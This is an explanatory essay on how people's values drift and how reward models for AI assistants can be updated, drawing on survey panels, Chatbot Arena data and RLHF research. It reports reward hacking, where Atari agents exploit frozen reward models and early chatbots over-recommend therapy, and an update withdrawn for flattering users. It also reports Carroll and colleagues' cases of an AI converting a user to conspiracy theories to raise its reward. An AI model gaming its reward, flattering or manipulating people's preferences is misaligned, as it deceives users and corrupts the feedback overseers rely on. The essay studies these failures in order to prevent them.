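Asking people the same question twice and counting how many answers changed doesn't show how much of the change is noise. Suppose everyone has a settled view and gives the answer that matches it 90% of the time. Then 18% of people will give different answers in the two rounds, although nobody's values have changed. If a tenth of them really do change their minds between rounds, the figure rises only to about 24%.

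One way to measure the noise is to repeat a question within a single sitting, because people's values are unlikely to change in 20 minutes. If 18% of answers differ within a sitting and 24% differ a year apart, the extra 6 points reflect something that changed during the year. Keswani and colleagues repeated questions within a sitting, but their measure of response stability pools those repeats with the ones from later sessions.

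Another way is to add a third round. People who merely slipped in the second round will mostly return to their old answer in the third, while people who changed their minds will mostly keep the new one. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, turn this idea into two competing models. In the settled dispositions model, person $i$'s answer in round $t$ is

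$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + U_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the average answer in that round, $U_i$ is how far the person's settled view lies from the average, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise that disappears by the next round. In the active updating model, each answer builds on the previous one:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \rho\, y_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how much carries over. Suppose answers from neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.8. If views are settled, answers from the first and third rounds will also correlate at 0.8. If people are updating, that correlation will fall to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With only two rounds, the models make the same prediction.

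Vaisey and Kiley applied this method to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three panels of people three times each, about two years apart. To give the updating model a fair chance, they also tried versions of it that include a settled component. Across 536 combinations of question and panel, settled views fitted better in 71% of cases and updating in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel. They asked whether people read a newspaper, go to bars or keep a gun at home. The gun result is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

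So when one person's answer changes, the best default assumption is that the change won't last. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same questions, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It found lasting change somewhat more often among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues.

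However, four years may be too short to detect slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels and found that adults keep changing, although the changes are small compared with the lasting differences between people. Vaisey and Kiley's method also can only show whether there is evidence that some people changed their minds, not estimate how many did.

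Noise can distort results even in a large sample. If 90% of people prefer A but everyone mistakenly picks the option they don't prefer 20% of the time, only 74% of the labels will favour A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels will put the two scores about 1.0 apart instead of 2.2. If annotators become more careless from one year to the next, a value that hasn't changed will seem to be weakening.

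### Fifty years of surveys

Over decades, some average answers change far too much for noise to explain. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) reports British results from the World Values Survey, in which people rate how justifiable various actions are on a ten-point scale. The General Social Survey's *homosex* counts record what Americans think of sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. Downey's *Sexual morality* analyses that question and three others about sex. The table shows some values that changed a lot and one that didn't.

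| View | Country | Early figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Britain | 12% (1981) | 66% (2022) |
| Divorce is justifiable | Britain | 18% (1981) | 64% (2022) |
| Avoiding a fare on public transport is justifiable | Britain | 2% (1981) | About 2% (2022) |
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" | United States | 11% (1973) | 61% (2022) |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | United States | 47% (1972) | 20% (2024) |

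The change was uneven. In the United States, the share who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations was still only 13% in 1990. Anyone extrapolating from the previous 17 years would have predicted almost no movement, just before one of the fastest changes on record. In Britain, acceptance was 33% in 2009 and doubled over the next 13 years.

Fast changes can also partly reverse. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% of Americans in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 65% in 2026. Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% to 37%, while support among Democrats stayed at 87%. A developer who tracked only the national average would miss that Republicans' values had moved three times as far as the average.

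Such large shifts are unusual. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) compared answers to 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Most answers barely changed, and only views on homosexuality changed a lot in most of the countries.

Downey suggests that objections based on immediate harm last longer than those based on religion or social norms. This fits the results for fare-dodging and bribery in Britain, and for adultery in the United States, which nearly everyone has condemned for 50 years. Divorce fits less well, because it can also hurt people but attitudes to it changed enormously. If Downey is broadly right, a reward model's scores for cheating and stealing should stay accurate much longer than its scores for questions about sex and family life.

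### Do people change their minds, or do new people replace them?

A society's average opinion can change even if no individual's does. Suppose 20% of the oldest fifth of the population approve of something. They die, and a new generation of the same size grows up, 70% of whom approve. National approval rises by 10 percentage points without anyone changing their mind. Demographers call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is a group of people born in the same period.

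Researchers can detect people changing their minds by following each cohort over time. In Britain, acceptance of homosexuality among people born before the end of the Second World War rose from 7% in 1981 to 44% in 2022. That rise probably overstates how many changed their minds, because the survivors in 2022 were mostly the youngest members, who may have been more accepting to begin with. The Baby Boomers are a better test because most of them were still alive, and their acceptance more than tripled, to 63%. *Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders*, a panel study from New Zealand, found that prejudice fell between 2014 and 2024 among people of different generations.

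Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compare the two processes with a simple ratio. They first predict people's answers from birth cohort alone, and then let each cohort's average rise or fall over time. The ratio, $\tau$, is the share of the second model's explanatory power that the first already has:

$$\tau = \frac{R^2_{\text{cohort only}}}{R^2_{\text{cohort and time}}}$$

A value of $\tau$ near 1 means that allowing cohorts to change their views barely improves the model's fit. For American views on homosexuality, $\tau$ is about 0.67. $\tau$ compares how well the models explain individual answers, so this doesn't mean that replacement caused two thirds of the change. In an artificial example where every cohort changed its views substantially, $\tau$ was still 0.72. Across the eight countries, topics that people find hard to discuss tended to have a higher $\tau$, while views on child-rearing and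 confidence in institutions changed more within cohorts.

A single survey can't distinguish lasting differences between generations from changes that come with age. If young adults are more liberal than old ones, they may stay that way for life, or they may become more conservative as they age. Rainey and Jackson (2026), in *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, examined this with 33 rounds of the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2022. Respondents said in which of six circumstances abortion should be legal. After adjustment for age and survey year, generations differed by at most about 0.3 circumstances. Support averaged about 4.0 circumstances among 25-year-olds and 3.6 among 80-year-olds, with the decline beginning at around age 40.

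The year of the survey mattered most in Rainey and Jackson's model. Leaving it out reduced the variation explained by 53%, compared with 13% for age and 7% for generation. But Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found that where views on abortion had changed a lot, differences between cohorts explained most of the change. The studies used different questions, and Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's method counts only steady trends, whereas American opinion on abortion has swung back and forth. Because a person's birth year is the survey year minus their age, researchers can't separate the effects of all three without making some assumption, and neither method fully avoids this problem.

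The difference affects whom developers should ask. A fixed panel of annotators can show whether people have changed their minds, but it can't detect cohort replacement because nobody new joins. Developers who want to measure both need to keep asking the same people and also recruit new ones as they reach adulthood.

### Rising standards for AI assistants

People's standards for AI assistants seem to change much faster than their moral values. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can pick a winner, call a tie or vote that both answers are bad. The analysis included only pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed.

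For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or about 21 points a year. Acceptance of homosexuality in Britain rose by only about 2.5 points a year at its fastest. The "both are bad" share rose in all 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Models improved so much during the study that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across all votes on the site, the "both are bad" share hardly changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

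Harder questions don't seem to explain most of the trend. The researchers didn't have the text of the prompts, but controlling for language, subject and difficulty barely reduced the trend, and it also appeared for easy prompts in English. Among voters who returned over at least a month, harshness rose by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month. The site identifies voters by their network address, so some "voters" may be several people who share a connection.

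Chen and colleagues found no such trend in which answer people preferred. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat. It had fallen somewhat in 2023, when there were far fewer votes. This is good news for reward models trained on preference pairs, because a label that ranks one answer above another should stay accurate longer than one that calls a single answer good. Models that learn from ratings or signs of user satisfaction are more likely to go out of date, since the same rating can mean something different a year later. These votes concern the general quality of answers, though, and people's views on how an assistant should treat others may change more slowly.

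Because standards rose for all models at once, Chen and colleagues could correct for the change. For each model with enough votes, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Developers could similarly measure drift in everyday norms by including the same old items in every new round of labelling.

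## How can a reward model be updated?

A reward model can go out of date even if people's values stay the same, because training keeps changing the policy it scores. Developers can fix this by collecting labels on the policy's latest behaviour. If people's values have changed, developers need labels from people today and must decide what to do with the old labels.

### When the policy changes and people don't

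In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without giving them the score. The agents learned from an expert's play and from comparisons between pairs of clips, each under two seconds. The agent and reward model trained together in a repeating cycle, in which the agent played for a while, an annotator compared clips of its recent play, and the reward model trained on the new labels. The largest labeling schedule used 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over training.

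In a test that Leike and colleagues reproduce, the researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model ought to make a game easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes that the reward model scored highly, so its reward rose while its game score collapsed.

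In most of the study's experiments, the annotator was a program that compared clips by the game's real score. Its preferences never changed, so value drift can't explain the failure. The more likely explanation is that the new agent reached situations the labelled clips hadn't covered.

Loopholes in a reward model don't last long if annotation continues. Once an agent exploits one often, the behaviour appears in the clips and the annotator marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in game scores during joint training, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback.

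Something similar can happen with everyday norms. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early Anthropic chatbots that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training had pushed the chatbots' harmlessness scores to the upper end of the range in the comparison data. Annotators had been asked to pick the more harmful of two responses, so the data gave little guidance on what a very good answer to a sensitive question looks like. The reward model had learned to penalize harmful responses, and recommending professional help was an easy way for the policy to avoid the penalty.

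### Collecting feedback as the policy trains

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models by repeating the whole procedure. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and then new policies on the combined data. They could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons of responses from several versions of the policy at once.

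They trained two policies on datasets of equal size to find out whether fresh comparisons were better or merely more numerous. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other had about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from an intermediate stage and 15,000 from the latest policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the second dataset. The test covered only helpfulness, but it is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

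The new comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of the original pairs and 67% of the pairs from the latest policies. As a policy improves, its responses differ from each other in subtler ways, so a reward model has to detect smaller differences to stay as accurate.

The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this cycle effective but expensive and slow. Even so, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely go through RLHF only once, and developers keep updating their preference data, safety policies and reward models.

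Recent research tries to make the cycle faster. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, compare three schedules:

| Schedule | Which policy writes the responses | What happens to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | It trains once, on all the labels |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 comparisons | It trains again from scratch on all labels so far |
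| Online | The current policy, which changes after every 64 comparisons | It changes slightly after every 64 comparisons |

Their best method works online, estimates how uncertain the reward model is, and uses that estimate to choose informative pairs. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it produced a policy that matched one trained offline on 200,000. Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training, which the researchers prevented by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy. Training the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, gave worse results, so a separate reward model still seems worth having.

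These experiments used a larger reward model in place of people. Google had trained this model on human feedback, and it provided all the choices and also evaluated the final policies. Because it never changed, the results are evidence about policy shift but not about value drift.

Much of the feedback that AI systems now train on doesn't come from people. In *CAFE* (2026), for example, one language model serves as both a search agent and its critic. After every 100 training steps as an agent, it trains once on preference pairs extracted from its own attempts. Feedback like this can keep a critic up to date with the agent, but not with changes in what people think.

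Policy shift is a bigger problem for a shared reward model. If ten developers train ten policies against it, each policy may exploit different loopholes, and comparisons of one policy's outputs may not reveal the loopholes that another exploits. The shared model would need new labels for outputs from all ten policies, which would reduce the savings from sharing.

### Giving old labels less weight

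Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons between two kinds of response, A and B. Annotators preferred A in 70% of the 800 old comparisons but in only 30% of the 200 recent ones. A therefore wins 560 + 60 = 620 comparisons, or 62%. A reward model trained on all of them equally will still score A higher, although recent annotators prefer B by more than two to one.

If each old comparison counts only a tenth as much as a new one, A's share becomes

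$$\frac{0.1 \times 560 + 60}{0.1 \times 800 + 200} = \frac{116}{280} \approx 41\%$$

and B wins. This costs precision. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{280^2}{800 \times 0.1^2 + 200 \times 1^2} \approx 377$$

So the developer paid for 1,000 comparisons but gets the precision of about 377. The estimate is also still 11 points above the recent figure, because there are so many old comparisons that they still carry 29% of the weight. Discarding the old comparisons would lower the estimate to 30%, but with only 200 left, the margin of error would be about six points either way.

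Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, turn this idea into a training method. They let the scores in the Bradley–Terry model depend on the time $t$ at which someone made a choice:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c, t) - r(x, y_r, t)\big)$$

The developer wants the scores for the present, time $T$, but has labels only from earlier times. The method therefore fits present-day scores to all the labels and shrinks each label's contribution to the loss as it ages:

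$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{c,i}, T) - r(x_i, y_{r,i}, T)\big)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the most recent period have a weight of 1, and labels $k$ periods older have a weight of $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a value the researchers often use, labels 45 periods older than the newest have a weight of about 0.1. If a period is a month, 45 periods is nearly four years.

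This loss can train a reward model, but Son and colleagues mainly use it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO calculates a reward by comparing the trained policy with the starting model, using the same formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare two language models. Putting this reward into the weighted loss gives non-stationary DPO, where "non-stationary" means that preferences may change over time.

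The paper also proves a limit on how badly the method can do. Regret is the gap between the average reward of the best possible policy and that of the trained one, as measured by present-day preferences. For policies that weigh up a fixed set of features, it satisfies

$$\text{regret} = \tilde{O}\big(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $B_T$ is a cap on the total change in preferences, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound doubles if $B_T$ is four times as large. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods need only four times as many when preferences are stable.

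The proof sets the discount at $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$. With 100 features and 100 periods, a total drift of 1 gives a discount of 0.99, and a total drift of 25 gives 0.95. The discount is lower when drift is larger because faster change makes old labels less useful. But a developer doesn't know the total drift in advance and would have to estimate it or guess.

### How well does discounting work?

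Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with simulated drift over 100 periods. One set of tests used survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA. The labels followed American opinion for the first third of the periods, shifted gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over the middle third, and stayed there for the last third. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt didn't help much.

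In other tests, the labels switched suddenly from one reward model's verdicts to another's. Discounting helped most when the switch was recent and reversed most of the labels, where it led by up to 20 percentage points. The two methods did about equally well when the switch reversed 70% of labels or fewer, or when nothing changed. So discounting seems to do little harm when there is no drift to correct.

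These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. For the switch from a helpfulness score to a safety score, the discount was set with a formula that includes the date of the switch, which no developer would know in advance. Most real changes in values are also far slower than a reversal of 70% of labels. But accuracy in a simpler simulation stayed above 80% for discounts from 0.5 to 0.97, so a rough guess at the discount may be good enough.

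A more basic limitation is that the method reacts to any difference between old and new labels, whatever its cause. The survey tests unintentionally illustrate this, because the change they tested was a change of country. If a developer began recruiting annotators in Brazil instead of the United States, discounting would gradually replace American preferences with Brazilian ones, even if nobody in either country had changed their mind. A batch of careless labels could also look like a trend, since participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues often changed their answers within days.

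Preference labels can also change just because the facts have changed. A plain-language summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives the example of the question "How good are language models at maths?", which had a different answer in 2025 than in 2020. A reward model that receives up-to-date facts in its input might not need new labels in these cases.

### Forgetting some things and keeping others

A single discount reduces the weight of every label at the same rate, even though some values change much faster than others. Britons' views on homosexuality changed greatly in 40 years, while their views on fare-dodging hardly changed. If old labels count for a tenth as much as new ones, a developer whose only data on keeping a friend's secret is ten old comparisons has the equivalent of one new comparison. Discounting therefore does the most damage to coverage of rare norms that haven't changed,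 which were already hard to cover.

Training an existing reward model only on new labels carries a similar risk. Each update changes parameters that the model also uses for what it learned earlier, so a model that learns new views about family life may get worse at recognising theft. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the study of how to avoid it. One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, as Bai and colleagues did. Another is to limit how much training can change the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks.

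*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) instead makes the model less confident only where its predictions have started to fail. In its narrow setting, a small network with about 100,000 parameters predicts how each of PRISM's participants would rate a response, and picks one of four responses that language models have already written. It then receives that person's rating of only the response it picked. The language models never change.

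The network has to balance picking the response it expects the user to like against trying others to learn more. It gives each response a total of

$$\hat{r} + c\,\varepsilon\,s$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted rating, $s$ is the network's uncertainty about it, $\varepsilon$ is the size of its recent errors for this user, and $c$ is a constant, which the researchers set to 4. Suppose a familiar kind of response has a predicted rating of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has 0.60 and 0.30. If recent errors average 0.05, the totals are 0.71 and 0.66, and the network picks the familiar response. If the user's tastes change and the errors grow to 0.30, the totals become 0.76 and 0.96, and it tries the unfamiliar one.

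In ordinary methods of this kind, uncertainty can only shrink as data accumulates, so it stays low even for predictions that are no longer true. PEARL raises uncertainty again after a surprisingly large error, but only for responses with features similar to those of the one it predicted wrongly. For example, if a user who wanted short answers starts wanting long ones, uncertainty about length should rise while uncertainty about formality stays low.

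To simulate drift, the researchers reversed some users' ratings, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the chosen responses by the end of each test.

| Method | Half of users change | Three quarters of users change |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Same method without restored uncertainty | 0.616 | 0.640 |
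| Keeps learning but never explores | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Never updated | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.542 | 0.537 |

The model that never updated did no better than random when half the users changed their preferences, and clearly worse than random when three quarters did. PEARL also beat methods that forget uniformly. One of these learns only from a recent window of data, and its best version scored 0.560 when half the users changed. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL did about as well as the method that never explores (0.681 against 0.684).

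This is good evidence that updating helps and that indiscriminate forgetting wastes information. It is weaker evidence that PEARL can detect which of a person's values have changed, because the simulation reversed all of a user's ratings at once. Someone who had wanted accurate answers would suddenly favour inaccurate ones, and people rarely change this way. A better test would reverse one preference, such as the preferred length of answers, and leave the others unchanged.

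PEARL also learns by sometimes giving people responses it predicts they will like less. This is harmless when it is learning how formal an email should be. A model of common sense would need limits on such experiments, because the system shouldn't send people cruel replies to test whether they still object to cruelty.

### What does retraining change?

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared a reward model before and after training on values. OpenAssistant had released two versions of a 435-million-parameter model. Both had trained on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries, and the later version had also trained on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. The researchers checked whether each version gave the higher score to the response people chose.

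| Before training on HH | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

Accuracy rose from 57% to 74%. The updated model was still wrong on 26% of the pairs in its training dataset, including 8% (almost 13,000 pairs) that it had got right before the update.

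Many of these failures may be due to the labels rather than the reward model. Revel and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to judge which responses were helpful and harmless. It found no difference between the two responses in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it usually agreed with the human label when the reward model got the pair right, but only 34% of the time when the reward model got the pair wrong both before and after. Some of the labels are probably mistakes, and others may reflect close calls. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also share a bias, so these judgments don't prove that the annotators were wrong.

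The update taught the model roughly what its makers intended. After allowing for 18 other features, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before the update and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. An update can move a model's values strongly in the right direction on average and still reverse thousands of its individual judgments.

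### Why the policy may not follow

An update to a reward model has no effect on users until it changes a policy. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied when this happens by tracking the positions that language models took during training. (The title refers to changes in models' values, not people's.) The study used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

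Most of the change came in the first stage, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration. Nearly all of this shift came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, made the same model 15 points more supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration.

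The researchers then trained the models on two common preference datasets, HH and UltraFeedback, with three methods. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, needs a reward model, while DPO and a simplified variant called SimPO do not. The table shows the rise in support, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
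| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which fits most of the figures, but a rise of 20 or 27 points on climate change is substantial. Their broader conclusion, that preference training usually moves values less than the first stage does, is still reasonable.

They attribute this to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected responses mostly express the same values and differ in things like tone and length. To test this, they had a language model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled all the supportive ones as preferred. DPO now made the small Llama model 53 points more supportive on immigration, and SimPO made it 15 points more supportive. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition.

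PPO barely changed the model in either direction. This is the most relevant result for reward models, because PPO was the only method that used one. The likely cause is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, since lowering it allowed larger changes. A developer could therefore collect excellent new labels, train an accurate new reward model, and still release a policy whose values have hardly changed.

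An update reaches users only if the new comparisons include responses that differ in the value at issue and the penalty leaves the policy room to change. Developers may also need to replace the example answers from the first stage. If those answers express the old values, the penalty will keep pulling the policy back towards those values.

### Rewriting the principles

Some developers could avoid part of this work by editing a document. If a generative reward model reads a written constitution each time it judges a response, a sentence added to the constitution can affect the next judgment. Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude in May 2023, some of them drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind the values it describes. OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how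 its models should behave, in May 2024 and has revised it several times, with a major revision in February 2025. In October 2025, the company added guidance on users who show signs of delusion or come to rely on a chatbot emotionally.

The October revision shows how quickly written principles can cover a new problem. Few annotators would ever have compared responses to a user who was losing touch with friends because of a chatbot, so a preference dataset might take years to cover a problem that a new paragraph can cover immediately. Anyone can also compare two dated versions of the principles and see what the company changed, whereas people have to test a new set of parameters to learn how it behaves differently from the old one. If the change turns out to be a mistake, the company can delete the paragraph.

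Editing the constitution doesn't change an already trained policy, so developers have to retrain the policy unless it reads the new text when it answers. If they use the constitution to label data for a scalar reward model, they also have to relabel the data and retrain that model. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, point out that retraining takes a lot of computing power and is the slowest way to correct a model's behaviour. They favour systems that also monitor and correct a model while it runs, because no training procedure can list every situation in advance.

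Written principles also reflect only the changes in values that the few people who edit them have noticed and decided to include. Annotators can reveal a change that nobody at the company has noticed, because their choices change even if they couldn't say why. And a general word such as "respectful" may have a different effect when developers switch to a new base model, even if the text stays the same.

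Editing a written principle works well when developers can state exactly what they want to change, for example that an assistant should no longer assume a user's spouse is of the opposite sex. New labels work better for gradual changes in tone and tact that people recognise but find hard to describe. Developers can also use each method to check the other. If new labels increasingly contradict a written principle, either the principle is out of date or the annotators are making a mistake, and developers should find out which.

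### Testing an update before release

Average accuracy is a poor test of a new reward model. In the comparison by Revel and colleagues, a gain of 17 points hid reversals on 8% of pairs. Developers should therefore run the old and new versions on the same pairs and have people read a sample of the pairs where the verdict changed. For example, if an update was meant to change views about family life, developers should explain any reversal on a question about theft.

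The test set needs recent labels to check that the model has learned what changed. It also needs labels on norms that should have stayed the same, to check that the model hasn't forgotten them. These norms should include rare ones that developers have chosen on purpose.

Rewording responses can expose a reward model that has learned style instead of substance. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword about 1% of the HH pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%, and changes in how positive a response sounded were the main predictor of new errors. A developer could run the same test before and after an update, and reject the update if it makes the model more sensitive to wording.

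None of this shows what a policy will do once it starts exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so developers also have to train a policy against it. Bai and colleagues describe an inexpensive way to detect this exploitation early. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed at first, but later the second model's were lower, a sign that the policy was exploiting mistakes only the first model made. The method misses any mistake that both reward models share, so people still need to compare versions of the policy from different points in training. When Anthropic's crowdworkers did this, their ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions.

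Developers of a shared reward model would have to repeat this test with several different policies, since a reward model that trains one policy well may fail with another. They would also have to warn the model's users that a system with a fixed cut-off score might block far more or far fewer responses after an update, even if the new model ranks every response in the same order.

Finally, developers can release the updated policy to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. Restoring an old reward model would not be enough in such a case, because the policy keeps what it learned from the faulty one. Developers therefore also need to keep earlier policies and record which reward model trained each one.

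## Should a model follow every change in values?

Developers who can update a reward model still have to decide which changes it should follow. A model trained on American opinion in 1973 and never updated would still rate same-sex relationships as wrong. But a model that follows every change in its labels will also pick up passing fashions, careless labels from tired annotators, and opinions that AI systems have spread. Changes caused by AI are the hardest to handle, because people may hold their new opinions sincerely.

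### When the AI can change the judge

Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each "cognitive state" $\theta$ that a person could be in. A cognitive state covers the person's preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects their judgment. An action $a_t$ by the AI can change both the state of the world, $s$, and the person's cognitive state, with probabilities

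$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same person may now score the same event differently at different times, so "maximise this person's reward" is no longer a complete instruction. Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the score that $R_\theta$ gives to step $t$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ be the person's cognitive state at the start, during step $t$ and at the end. The total could then use the person's initial, current or final judgments:

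$$\text{initial: } \sum_t r_t(\theta_0) \qquad \text{current: } \sum_t r_t(\theta_t) \qquad \text{final: } \sum_t r_t(\theta_{\text{end}})$$

One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how much the choice matters. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates the life whenever he lives it. He won't write unless his AI assistant encourages him, and the assistant decides whether to do so just before each of three years. If it encourages him, he spends the year writing and is unhappy from the first day. If it doesn't, he doesn't write, and his ambition returns. The ambitious Derek gives a year of writing 10 points, and the unhappy Derek gives it −10. Both give 0 to a year without writing. If current preferences count, the unhappy Derek judges every year of writing.

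| Assistant's plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage him every year | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Encourage him for two years, then stop | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule picks a different plan. Judging by Derek's initial preferences gives him three years of a life he hates, for the sake of an ambition he no longer has by then. A reward model that developers train once and never update carries the same risk. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a client's early preferences. If the client at first endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

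An assistant judged by Derek's final preferences stops encouraging him just in time for his ambition to return, so that he looks back on his years of writing with approval. The assistant thus influences the preferences used to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles this rule, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A policy can therefore gain by persuading or flattering them.

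Judging by current preferences seems sensible for Derek, but it can reward a system for changing someone's preferences. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He gives 10 each time the system leaves him alone. The first time it showed him conspiracy theories, he would still judge by his old views and give −100. He would then become a conspiracy theorist and give 100 each time it showed him more. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does best by converting him. Regular retraining wouldn't correct this, because once he was converted, Bob's labels would favor conspiracy theories.

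Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's but a different story. She is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her off the sofa. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, a rule based only on the scores cannot treat them differently.

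Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each has a drawback. Under one, the AI judges actions by the preferences people would have developed without it. That AI can't help anyone improve on those preferences, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. Under another, the AI plans only one step ahead, which prevents slow manipulation but favours clickbait. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person that could arise would prefer it to the AI doing nothing. This protects Bob but also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

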